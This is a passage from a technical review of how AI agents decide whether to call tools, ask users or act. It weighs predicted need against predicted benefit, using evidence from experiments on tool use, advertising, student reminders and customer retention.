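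Benefit also tends to vary less than need, so an error of the same size is more likely to put people in the wrong order. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2026) studies how organisations choose who should receive an advert, a reminder or a discount. In one example, two people's baseline chances of acting, without the intervention, are 10% and 20%. The intervention raises these chances by 5.5 and 9.2 percentage points, so the benefits differ by only 3.7 points. If every estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the estimates put the baselines in the wrong order 1% of the time and the benefits in the wrong order 19% of the time. If the benefit estimates have twice that error, as in the calculation above, they are in the wrong order 33% of the time.

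Branching reduces the problem by running both choices from the same state. If a share x of n pairs have different results and the average difference is D, the standard error of D is

√((x − D²) / n)

Suppose there are 50 pairs, the two results in each pair are unrelated, and the difference in success rates is close to zero. Then x, the share of pairs whose results differ, is 48%, and the standard error is again 9.8 points. But both attempts from a hard state often fail, and both from an easy state often succeed, so fewer pairs differ. The standard error falls to 6.3 points if 20% of pairs differ and to 4.5 points if 10% do.

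Pairing removes the variation between states but not the random variation within each run. Fifty pairs of independent runs from a single state would give no more precise an estimate than 100 unpaired runs from it. Pairing therefore helps more with estimating the average benefit over many states than the benefit in any one state.

### Need and utility in tool calls

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares need and benefit as guides to when a model should use a tool. In the paper's terms, a model needs the tool if its answer without it falls below an acceptable standard. The *utility* of a call is its benefit before cost, measured as the score with the tool minus the score without it. *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the cost. If a developer can pay for only K calls, the best choice is the K calls with the largest positive gains.

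The experiments used six open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The web search tasks were to describe 500 entities mentioned in real chat logs and to answer 500 questions from real users and 314 short factual questions. The calculator tasks were to solve 1,319 word problems containing large numbers, multiply several numbers together and square numbers of up to 40 digits. Each model did the tasks without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice of whether to call it.

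On the entity task, the score is the share of claims in the answer that a judge model marks as correct. Wu and colleagues sort the scores into low, middle and high bands, and count any answer that scores below 0.9 as showing need. The table shows the results when GPT-OSS-120B had to search.

| Answer without search | Moved to a higher band | Same band | Moved to a lower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 with need | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
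| 150 already good | – | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |

For example, search made the answer about "Sky Blue" worse. Without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. The search results were about football clubs, and the answer based on them scored 0.58.

Chance may explain some of these changes. An answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, and the judge may mark the same claim differently a second time. Grading a second answer written without search would have shown how often such changes happen by chance. The average is more reliable, and search raised it from 0.61 to 0.76.

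Models often chose badly when left to decide for themselves, as their scores on the entity task show.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities and gained nothing, although searching for a perfectly chosen 39% would have raised its score to 0.94. No gate could achieve that full improvement, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and picking the better of two answers would raise its score even if search were useless.

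Wu and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict need and utility from a model's hidden state, like the difficulty probes described earlier. The need estimator is trained only on answers without the tool, while the utility estimator is trained on answers with and without it. Across 18 combinations of open model and search task, the need estimator had an average AUROC of 0.68, and the utility estimator averaged 0.63 at predicting an improvement. Giving the utility estimator a description of the tool did not reliably help.

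Ranking by predicted need worked well on the entity task when searches were limited. The six open models averaged 0.65 without search and 0.79 when they always searched. When the need estimator selected at most 40% of the entities to search for, the average was 0.74, which is about two thirds of the gain from always searching.

The results were more mixed over all the tasks. With a 40% budget, the need estimator beat the model's own choices in 19 of the 30 combinations of open model and task, tied in 4 and lost in 7. These counts leave out the squaring task, where some results are missing. Even this comparison gives the estimator an advantage, because the model's "choices" were the first calls it requested until the budget ran out.

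Wu and colleagues conclude that need is much easier to estimate than utility, which they leave as an open problem. The entity task only weakly supports preferring need. Without a budget limit, the need estimator averaged 0.78 and the utility estimator 0.76, but the need estimator called for a search 77% of the time and the utility estimator 62%. Search usually helps on this task, so calling more often raises the score. Each estimator scored about 0.02 higher than random calls at the same rate would have. The stronger argument for need is that its estimator did about as well, and the developer can train it without running the tool.

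### When need tracks benefit

Need can stand in for benefit when the recovery rate r and disruption rate d are the same in every state. If the agent fails with probability p, the benefit is then p(r + d) − d, which rises linearly with p. A good failure score therefore also ranks states correctly by benefit, and the developer needs only the average r and d from a pilot to find the threshold.

Wu and colleagues' scores are enough to calculate both rates for tasks with right and wrong answers. The last column gives the chance of failure above which a call helps on average.

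| Model and task | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers spoiled | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, squaring with a calculator | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, short factual questions with search | 66% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions with search | 31% | 29% | 48% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, word problems with a calculator | 10% | 56% | 84% |

Predicting need works very well in the squaring task, where the calculator fixes every wrong answer and spoils none. It works poorly for Mistral on word problems, where the model often failed to use the calculator properly. There, the need estimator called the calculator for 43% of the problems and lowered Mistral's score from 0.52 to 0.43. Compared with never using the calculator, following the need estimator on word problems raised the score of one of the six open models by 0.01, made no difference for three,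 and lowered the scores of two.

As with the critic that interrupted agents, the harm came from false alarms, where the estimator flagged right answers as wrong. A developer could reduce this harm by calling the calculator only when failure is at least 84% likely, but few problems may meet that threshold, and the calculator can correct only about a tenth of the wrong answers anyway.

The rates r and d are rarely the same in every state, and rescues often become less common as tasks get harder. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe this with a *threshold model*, in which a person acts when a hidden score crosses a threshold and the intervention adds a fixed amount δ to that score. If s is the chance of success without the intervention and F is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, the benefit is

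F(F⁻¹(s) + δ) − s

For example, an intervention that doubles the odds of success raises a 5% chance by 4.5 points, a 40% chance by 17 points and a 90% chance by 4.7 points. The benefit is largest when the initial chance is about 41%. Above that point, lower confidence means more benefit, so need is a good guide for an agent that usually succeeds. Below it, the benefit shrinks as confidence falls, and a gate that prioritizes the neediest states uses its limited interventions on those it can rarely rescue.

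Medical researchers often make a similar assumption when they use a patient's risk to predict how much a treatment will help. A treatment that halves the odds of a heart attack cuts a 20% risk to 11% and a 2% risk to 1%. If nearly all patients have risks well below 50%, the patients at highest risk are also those who benefit most, so doctors can treat them first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that clinical researchers distinguish this approach from separately estimating how each patient's characteristics change the effect, a method that can exaggerate the differences between patients.

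*The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) explains more broadly why predictions of an outcome can rank people by benefit. It defines *amenability* as how easily an intervention can influence someone. A predictive score can substitute for benefit when people's characteristics affect both the score and the benefit through amenability, and both increase with it. If the score is also less noisy than an estimate of the benefit, it can rank people more accurately.

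When a model is deciding whether to search, knowing less about the topic could make it both more likely to fail and more likely to benefit from searching. Its chance of failure would then indicate how much a search would help. This no longer holds if the model also fails for reasons that search can't fix, such as faulty reasoning, because a failure score doesn't separate the two causes.

### When a noisy estimate leads to worse decisions

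An inaccurate estimate of benefit can still lead to the right decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision to intervene depends only on which side of a threshold the benefit falls. Suppose the threshold is zero and the true benefit is 5 points. A predictor that always gives 20 points overestimates the benefit by 15 but still leads to the correct decision to intervene. A predictor that is right on average, with a standard error of 6 points, has a much smaller squared error, but about 20% of its estimates are negative and lead to the wrong decision.

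A simple measure of need can resemble the first predictor, with a large *bias* (consistent error) and little *variance* (random error). A direct estimate of benefit can resemble the second. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2020) makes the same argument about choosing a playlist-generating algorithm for each listener, and shows that low variance can make up for some kinds of high bias. It can't make up for bias in the wrong direction, because a score that is consistently too high will consistently lead to harmful interventions.

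Whether the noise matters depends on how much benefit varies among states with the same need. States A and B have the same confidence, but an intervention gains 30 points in A and loses 15 in B. In another pair of equally common states, it gains 10 points in one and 5 in the other. The table compares intervening in every state with using a gate that intervenes only when it estimates a positive benefit. The comparison assumes that the gate's estimate is right on average and has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points.

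| Benefit in the two states | Intervene in both | Use the noisy estimate of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| +30 and −15 | 7.5 points | 12.3 points |
| +10 and +5 | 7.5 points | 5.0 points |

The same noisy estimate adds 4.8 points in the first case and loses 2.5 in the second. When both benefits are positive, the estimate's only possible effect is to make the agent wrongly withhold the intervention.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove a related result for a budget that covers a fixed share of cases. Suppose the developer already ranks cases by the average benefit at each level of need. Small corrections to that ranking change the decision only for cases near the cutoff. A direct estimate of benefit improves the decisions there if

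variance of true benefit at the cutoff > mean squared error of the estimate at the cutoff

The variance on the left is measured among cases whose need predicts the same average benefit. If need accounts for nearly all of the variation in benefit, a separate estimate of benefit adds little, even when benefit varies enormously overall.

### Evidence from students, advertising and retention

Targeting the people who seem to need help most can fail even when the intervention seldom does harm. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers found no evidence that the reminders made any group of students less likely to file.

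If the college could remind only half of the students, choosing them at random would be expected to achieve half of the total gain. A *causal forest*, which estimates each student's benefit from many characteristics, achieved 68%. Athey and colleagues' preferred method achieved about 75%. It first predicts how likely each student is to file without a reminder, then combines this with a simple model of the reminder's effect. Choosing the students least likely to file did very poorly, because many of them were so far from filing that a reminder would not make a difference.

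This result counts against treating the neediest first and against estimating benefit with the most flexible method available. Predicted need contained most of the useful information, but an experiment was needed to learn that students in the middle should be treated first.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that which method works best can depend on the budget. They used data from an advertising experiment with 14 million people and ranked the people in several ways. The table shows how many extra website visits each ranking would produce per 1,000 people in the whole population. Methods that need data on people who had been shown adverts use data on a million of them.

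| Who sees the advert first | Advertise to the top 1% | Advertise to the top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People most likely to visit anyway | 0.29 | 10.23 |
| People whose chance of visiting is closest to 50% | 0.61 | 10.23 |
| People with the highest average effect at their baseline | 0.63 | 10.23 |
| People with the highest individually estimated effect | 1.73 | 10.14 |

Individual estimates of benefit nearly tripled the gain from a narrow campaign but brought no detectable improvement to a broad one, even with data on 8.3 million people shown adverts. One likely reason is that the cutoff for a broad campaign falls among people who almost never visit the site, and their benefits are all close to zero. By analogy, predicting benefit may be most worthwhile for an agent that can make a resource-intensive handoff in only a few states. The analogy is loose because large benefits may be more common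 across an agent's states than across the people a campaign could target.

The best-known evidence for predicting benefit comes from companies trying to keep customers. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) combined two field experiments with machine learning and found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to target. Targeting customers by their estimated response to the retention offer worked considerably better than targeting them by risk. Fernández-Loría and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the highest-risk customers nearly always left whatever the company did. Risk was also almost unrelated to responsiveness, and the offer drove some customers away. A better risk threshold could exclude customers who would leave anyway, but it couldn't identify those the offer would drive away.

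That harm can be large. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016), a mobile phone company encouraged some customers to switch to cheaper plans. Within three months, 10% of the customers it contacted had cancelled, compared with 6% of those it left alone. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the experiment covered 65,000 customers, and the contact may have alerted some of them to how much they were spending.

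Other companies have done well by contacting high-risk customers. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports that phoning likely leavers cut the share who left from 17.2% to 15.3%. The calls helped this group, but the result doesn't show that it was the best group to call. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, two field experiments supported ranking customers by the extra profit from contacting them, after costs.

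### Correcting a need score with a small experiment

A developer can combine a failure score trained on thousands of logs with benefit data from a few hundred branches. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping the existing score and correcting it with a small experiment, and describes three ways to do so.

| Method | What the experiment changes | When it suits |
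|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | Converts the score into an estimated benefit but keeps the ranking | Little experimental data, and a score that already ranks cases well |
| Correction | Adjusts the score where it leads to wrong effect sizes, rankings or decisions | More data |
| Model-based | Uses the score as one feature in a new model of benefit | Plenty of data, and other features that matter |

The monotonic method can't help if the score ranks states badly. If a failure score ranks hopeless states first, a developer could instead use the threshold model and estimate a single number, δ, from runs with the intervention.

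For example, suppose the existing score gives accurate chances of success and a pilot finds that the intervention doubles the odds. Suppose also that the intervention is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. By the benefit formula, the gate should fire when the agent's chance of success is between 13% and 77%. An ordinary confidence threshold would also fire below 13%, where the intervention helps too little to be worthwhile. Calibration matters here because the formula starts from the true chance of success.

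Fernández-Loría and colleagues used a simulation to test how much data this takes. The chance of success without the intervention ranged from 10% to 80%, and the intervention shifted everyone's log-odds by the same amount, δ. They scored rankings from 0% for choosing at random to 100% for the best possible ranking. Ranking people from the highest baseline down scored 25%. Ranking them by how close their baseline was to 50% scored 88% without any experiment, and estimating δ from 150 people who received the intervention raised the score to 99%. Estimating benefit separately for each of 50 groups took about 650,000 people to do as well.

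The simulation favours the simple method because it assumes that everyone with the same baseline has the same benefit and that the baselines are known. When the researchers let benefits differ so that the baseline left 75% of the variation unexplained, the method scored only 50% with 150 people. The separate estimates overtook it at about 1,600 people.

A small experiment is also better at ranking states than at finding where the benefit covers the cost. With 100 runs that use the intervention, an estimate that it doubles the odds of success would have a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, no state gains as much as 10 points, so the gate should never fire. At the top, it should fire whenever the chance of success without the intervention is between about 6% and 84%. A developer with a fixed budget needs only the ranking, but one who pays for every call also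 needs a precise estimate of δ.

A single δ also treats the intervention as helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, so it can't separate A from B. If the developer suspects that the effect depends on the available evidence, the model can use one δ for states where the agent has found relevant evidence and another for states where it hasn't. This takes more data than estimating one value but far less than estimating the effect of every feature.

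### Choosing what to predict

Sorting the pairs of runs from a pilot by predicted need and counting rescues and disruptions at each level gives a working rule.

| What the pilot finds | What to predict |
|---|---|
| Few disruptions, and most rescues where need is high | Need |
| Disruptions mainly where need is low | Need, with a threshold at the break-even point |
| Few rescues where need is highest | Need, corrected with experimental data |
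| Some kinds of state gain and others lose at the same level of need | Benefit |

With only a few dozen pairs, the developer should lean towards predicting need if disruptions are rare. If disruptions are common, a small sample isn't enough to justify a need gate, because one wrong threshold can do a lot of damage. It is safer to use the overall average to decide whether to always or never intervene until there are enough data to identify the states that benefit.

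The developer has to read the last row of the table carefully, because one pair from each state can't show whether the states differ or the runs were lucky or unlucky. Rescues and disruptions at the same level of need justify a benefit model only if some feature known before the decision separates them. The developer can look for such a feature in half of the pairs and check it in the other half. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend making the final comparison on held-out experimental data, at the share of cases the budget will cover. For an agent, that means setting the need gate and the benefit gate to trigger the same number of interventions and comparing how many tasks the agent completes with each.

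## Choosing repeatedly among several actions

The gates described so far mostly make a yes-or-no decision. An assistant handling a request can often ask the user, look something up, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't, and it has to choose again after every turn. Predicting need is less useful here, because knowing that the assistant will probably fail does not show which of the four actions would help.

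### Putting the actions on one scale

*Agents' Last Doubt* compares such actions by subtracting penalties from the chance of success. The utility of action a in state x is

Q(x, a) = P(success) − λ × interaction cost − η × P(critical error)

The interaction cost is based on a fixed value for each type of step, such as a question or a lookup. A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η set how much each penalty counts, and both are 1 by default.

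Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a duplicate hotel booking, and the account contains two similar bookings. The numbers in this table are invented, and λ = 1 throughout.

| First action | Success | Interaction cost | Critical error | Utility if η = 1 | Utility if η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which booking to cancel | 92% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Search the user's messages | 88% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
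| Suspend one booking | 80% | 0.04 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Cancel one booking | 82% | 0.01 | 12% | 0.69 | −0.39 |

Asking is the most likely to succeed, but with η = 1 it has the lowest utility of the four, slightly below cancelling a booking at once. Searching has the highest because it is almost as likely to work and takes less of the user's time. With η = 10, asking is best and cancelling at once is by far the worst. A weight of 1 makes an unauthorised cancellation no worse than an ordinary failure, which is probably too lenient for most irreversible actions. Choosing the right weight requires a judgement about harm that better calibration can't provide.

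An agent also needs a separate probability for each kind of error. *CATWAY* (2026) derives rules for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If the instruction can only be good or bad, calibrated confidence and known penalties are enough for the robot to choose. It executes above one threshold, refuses below another and asks in between. With four classes of instruction and the paper's penalties, executing is better than asking only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds a weighted sum of the other three probabilities, with weights of 5, 2 and 18. A robot that is 94% sure an instruction is clear should execute it if the other 6% falls in the class with weight 2, and ask if it falls in the class with weight 18.

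*CASEL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to checks before a tool call, such as verifying it, trying it in a sandbox or asking for approval. It chooses the check m that minimises

p⁽ᵐ⁾ × harm + λ × compute + μ × interaction

where p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the probability of failure that remains after that check. The rule therefore needs a forecast for each option.

This rule accounts only for the current step, so it can undervalue keeping options open. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 argument by the economists Arrow and Fisher that delaying an irreversible choice has value when new information may arrive. *Metis AI* argues that optimising expected value systematically underweights this value. That is true of a calculation that covers only the current step, but one that includes the agent's later decisions already counts the value of being able to change course.

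### Training a controller on executed outcomes

*Agents' Last Doubt* collected 1,036 decision points from 82 families of related tasks in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an assistant talks to a user and calls tools. From each point, the study ran a separate branch for each permitted action, forcing that action for one turn and then letting the original agent finish. This gave 3,115 outcomes: 1,028 for asking, 1,008 for searching, 861 for reversible changes and 218 for irreversible ones.

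Critical errors followed 4.3% of the forced questions and 3.7% of the forced irreversible actions. The two groups cover different decision points, so the difference doesn't mean that asking is more dangerous. Asking one question evidently does little to stop the agent from making a critical error later. Halving or doubling η made no clear difference to the controller's results.

The controller, SURE-Act, is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads the last twelve turns and a candidate action, predicts success, cost and critical error, and chooses the action with the highest predicted utility. Its training combines the squared error of these predictions with a *ranking loss*. If action a did better than action b by a measured gap g, the ranking loss for that pair is

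max(0, g − (Q̂ₐ − Q̂_b))

where Q̂ is predicted utility. The loss is zero once the controller puts a ahead of b by at least g. Squared error also rewards the controller for recognising that a task is easy, which raises the predictions for all the actions together and doesn't help it choose. The ranking loss depends only on the differences between actions. Adding it raised the average utility of the chosen actions by 0.0309 across 330 ways of dividing the task families into training, validation and test sets, with an improvement in 250 of them.

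When each label comes from a single run, the ranking loss favours the action that wins more often over the one with the higher average. For example, an action that gains 0.9 in 11% of runs and loses 0.1 in the other 89% gains 0.01 on average, but the ranking loss places it below the alternative. The same tendency could favour an action that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous, which is a serious concern when errors are irreversible. The squared-error part of the training moves predictions back towards the averages, but it isn't guaranteed to move them far enough.

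In a separate comparison of 18 ways to choose an action, SURE-Act beat the best fixed action by 0.0092. Perfect choices would have beaten it by 0.1107, so SURE-Act achieved about 8% of the possible gain. A threshold on stated confidence that took costs into account came second, with a gain of 0.0024. Stated confidence without costs did 0.0111 worse than the best fixed action. On 89 new task families, SURE-Act had no advantage over the best fixed action.

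A test using 24 pairs of situations written by the researchers suggests why. The same fact was missing in both versions of each pair, but in one the agent could find it in the environment, and in the other only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred looking the fact up to asking the user in both versions of every pair. It had not learned to consider where the information was, which is most of what an agent needs to know to choose between searching and asking.

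Choosing the action with the highest predicted value also biases the estimate upward. If four actions are each worth 0.50 and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the chosen action's predicted value will average about 0.60. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found this effect in calibrated models that select the best of 16 answers. Confidence in the selected answers was too high in 111 of 113 combinations of models. A gate that compares the intervention with the highest predicted value to an accurate forecast for leaving the agent alone would therefore intervene too often.

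### From one intervention to many

Each SURE-Act label measures the outcome of forcing one turn and then letting the agent make its own choices. If the controller also forces the next turn, the label no longer describes what happens. For example, a search might raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points because the agent then uses the results. A controller that forces a search at every turn leaves the agent no turn in which to use them.

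Perfect predictions would avoid this problem. Suppose a controller always chooses an action at least as good as the original agent's own choice, assuming the original agent takes over afterwards. A standard theorem in reinforcement learning then guarantees that making all of these choices in succession does at least as well as the original agent. With perfect predictions, the controller would assign no value to a search on the last turn. SURE-Act's predictions are far from perfect, and they come from states the original agent reached, not from states that follow a series of overrides. SURE-Act also cannot leave the agent alone for a turn.

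When SURE-Act controlled the whole run, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered ToolSandbox's Overall Score by 0.0707. This score measures progress through a task's milestones and drops to zero if the agent makes a critical error. The researchers therefore added a stopping rule. When the controller proposes the same type of action three times in a row, it permanently returns control to the agent without carrying out the third proposal. Overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose to 0.0344 above that of the unmodified agent.

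The stopping rule makes repeated interventions rarer, so the agent makes most of its own choices, which matches the assumption behind the labels. The rule doesn't estimate the effect of repeated interventions. Another test, with an 8-billion-parameter agent, varied how many identical proposals it takes before the controller stops intervening.

| Identical proposals before stopping | Share of decisions overridden | Gain on development tasks | Gain on new task families |
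|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9–10% | +0.0376 | +0.0355 |
| 3 | 19–20% | +0.0358 | +0.0225 |
| 4 | 31–32% | +0.0353 | +0.0044 |
| 5 | 42–44% | +0.0119 | −0.0072 |

The researchers had fixed the limit at three before seeing these results, but a limit of two did at least as well. A single early intervention could help a lot if the controller chose it well. When the researchers forced only the first action and picked the best action for each development task in hindsight, the score was 0.15 higher than the best of four ordinary runs.

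### How certain the gains are

The smallest agent had the largest end-to-end gain, 0.0575. The intervals in the table come from resampling whole task families, which is the right way to test whether a gain would carry over to new kinds of task. Reshuffling the same families into new training and test sets makes the results look much more certain than they are.

| Agent and tasks | Gain with stopping rule | 95% interval | Change without stopping rule |
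|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, development families | +0.0344 | −0.0189 to 0.0804 | −0.0707 |
| Qwen3-8B, new families | +0.0216 | −0.0211 to 0.0661 | −0.1909 |
| Qwen3-4B, new families | +0.0575 | −0.0063 to 0.1303 | −0.1616 |
| Qwen3-14B, new families | +0.0252 | – | – |

All three intervals include zero. The harm from constant intervention is much clearer than the benefit from occasional intervention.

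It is also uncertain whether the trained controller's choices matter. The researchers compared it with a schedule that intervened about as often but always used the same action. The controller scored 0.0197 higher, with an interval from −0.0043 to 0.0437, and a repeat gave a difference of 0.0136 with a wider interval. Both intervals come from reshuffling the same families, so they probably understate the uncertainty. Choosing the right action probably contributes little to any real gain on the new families, because SURE-Act could not beat a fixed action at single decisions there.

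The rate of critical errors rose by 2.2, 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points in the three settings for which the researchers report it. The overall score still rose because the agent made more progress on its tasks. For a developer who cares mainly about irreversible harm, this is not an improvement.

### The case for calibrated probabilities

A capable model may not need a trained controller to choose among actions. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the model calibrated probabilities and the penalty for each action, and lets it reason about whether exploring is worthwhile. A right answer is worth 1, and each exploratory step multiplies that value by a discount factor. The paper tests this approach with Qwen3-8B in three settings.

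| Setting | Way to explore | Reward without supplied probabilities | Reward with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the prize in one of three boxes | Check a box | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Answer factual questions | Retrieve a document | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Read a data file of unknown format | Test one feature of the format, or run code | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | The same | 0.259 | 0.268 |

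In one of the box problems, the prize has a 68% chance of being in box B, 28% in C and 4% in A, and each check multiplies the reward by 0.2. Guessing B immediately gives an expected reward of 0.68, while checking B first gives 0.19. When the model had these probabilities and could reason before acting, it made this comparison and guessed B. With reasoning switched off, it checked A, then B, and guessed C. Over 100 problems, the model followed the best strategy 94% of the time with both probabilities and reasoning, 23% with reasoning alone and 20% with probabilities alone.

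The "best strategy" may need correcting. Ding and colleagues write that the agent should check a box whenever the probability of its best guess is below the discount. But with three equally likely boxes and a discount of 0.4, guessing immediately is worth 0.33, while checking first is worth 0.27.

Calibration matters most in the question-answering test. Without retrieval, the model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618. If that confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 84%. Retrieval raised accuracy to 57.8%, but the value of a correct answer after retrieval was multiplied by a discount factor between 0.10 and 0.65. Even at 0.65, retrieving was worthwhile only when the model had less than a 38% chance of answering correctly without it. An agent that applied this rule to the raw confidence would hardly ever have retrieved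 anything. Recalibration cut the calibration error to 0.029.

The improvement in reward was small, though, and with 1,000 questions the lead of 0.010 over the model's own judgement could be due to chance. A rule that ignored the individual question and compared only the two average accuracies would retrieve whenever the discount was above 0.39, and would earn a reward of about 0.26.

In the file-reading task, the agent must work out which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses and whether to skip a header row. A small model estimates these from the file's name. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without the estimates always ran a test before trying any code, whatever the penalty for each action. An agent trained with them sometimes ran code first when the penalty for doing so was low. The estimates clearly improved results at the two settings where the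 penalty for running code was no higher than for a test, but not at the other two.

The quality of the probabilities mattered here too. When Ding and colleagues swapped some of the probabilities between right and wrong options, the average reward fell to 0.251. This was the same as with uniform probabilities, and lower than the 0.259 earned by the trained agent that received no probabilities. Confidently wrong probabilities lowered the reward to 0.203.

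### What the agent knows about exploring

In all three settings, the agent has information about what exploring achieves as well as its chance of being right. It knows that checking a box always reveals whether the prize is there, and that testing a file always returns the correct format. For the factual questions, Ding and colleagues measured how often the model was right after retrieval on a separate set of questions, and included the figure in the prompt. The agent should retrieve when

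γ × p_ret ≥ p_direct

where γ is the discount, p_ret is the chance of a right answer after retrieval and p_direct is the chance without it. With γ = 0.5 and p_ret = 58%, the agent should retrieve when its confidence is below 29%. A bare confidence score supplies only p_direct. The developer has to run the intervention to learn p_ret.

The method uses the same p_ret for every question, so it can't distinguish questions that retrieval would answer from those where it would find nothing useful. Using one value is reasonable when retrieval works about equally well across questions, which is one of the cases where a threshold on calibrated confidence is enough.

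*Agents' Last Doubt* compared SURE-Act with an adapted Calibrate-Then-Act rule. The adapted rule scored 0.1438 lower, and the interval from 0.0583 to 0.2367 excludes zero even after resampling task families. But the adapted rule overrode the agent at every decision point, mostly to ask questions, while SURE-Act, with its stopping rule, did so at only 19% of them. Removing the stopping rule lowered SURE-Act's score by 0.105 in the main evaluation, nearly three quarters of that gap. Much of the difference may therefore come from how often each method intervened.

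The comparison also leaves out the central part of the published system. Ding and colleagues give the probabilities to the acting model, which reasons about them and can learn to use them through further training. The adapted version is a single decision rule added to an unchanged agent. Its low score is a good reason not to apply that rule at every turn, but it doesn't show how the full system would perform in ToolSandbox.

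### Confidence in a call and confidence in an answer

An agent that uses tools can be wrong about whether a call is warranted and about whether its final answer is right. Lin and colleagues write that these two kinds of confidence can be miscalibrated in different directions, so each needs its own calibration and threshold. Suppose an agent underestimates how often it should search and overestimates how often its answers are right. A single correction that lowered both estimates would make its confidence in its answers more accurate, but it would also make the agent search even less.

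Lin and colleagues credit this finding to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), but that paper measured how confident a small model was in its wrong answers when it used different types of tool. After training with web search, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions and from 86% to 97% on another. After training with a code interpreter, it fell from 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of maths problems. A threshold for accepting answers should therefore depend on which tool produced them, but these results do not measure the model's confidence in its decision to call a tool.

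*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models often called tools for questions they could already answer, while some, including Qwen3-8B, often failed to call a tool for questions they got right less than 20% of the time without one. Search agents in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) also made both kinds of mistake. The agent that was least likely to answer before it had enough evidence was the most likely to hold off answering once it had enough.

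Training can fix one kind of error and worsen another. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose among answering, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting it could not help. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 69% to 72% and cut hallucinated tool calls from 41% to 6%, but false direct answers rose from 17% to 25%. The share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. A reward that also favoured higher uncertainty for wrong decisions raised accuracy to 81% and cut false direct answers to 5%, but hallucinated tool calls were at 18%, compared with 6% after ordinary training.

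Even an accurate belief may not affect what an agent does. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied agents that asked which draft a user meant when there was only one. In four of the five model families tested, the model's internal representation correctly marked the request as unambiguous, but altering that representation did not change whether the agent asked. To stop those questions, the developer would have had to change how the agent chose its action, because better calibration would have had no effect on them.
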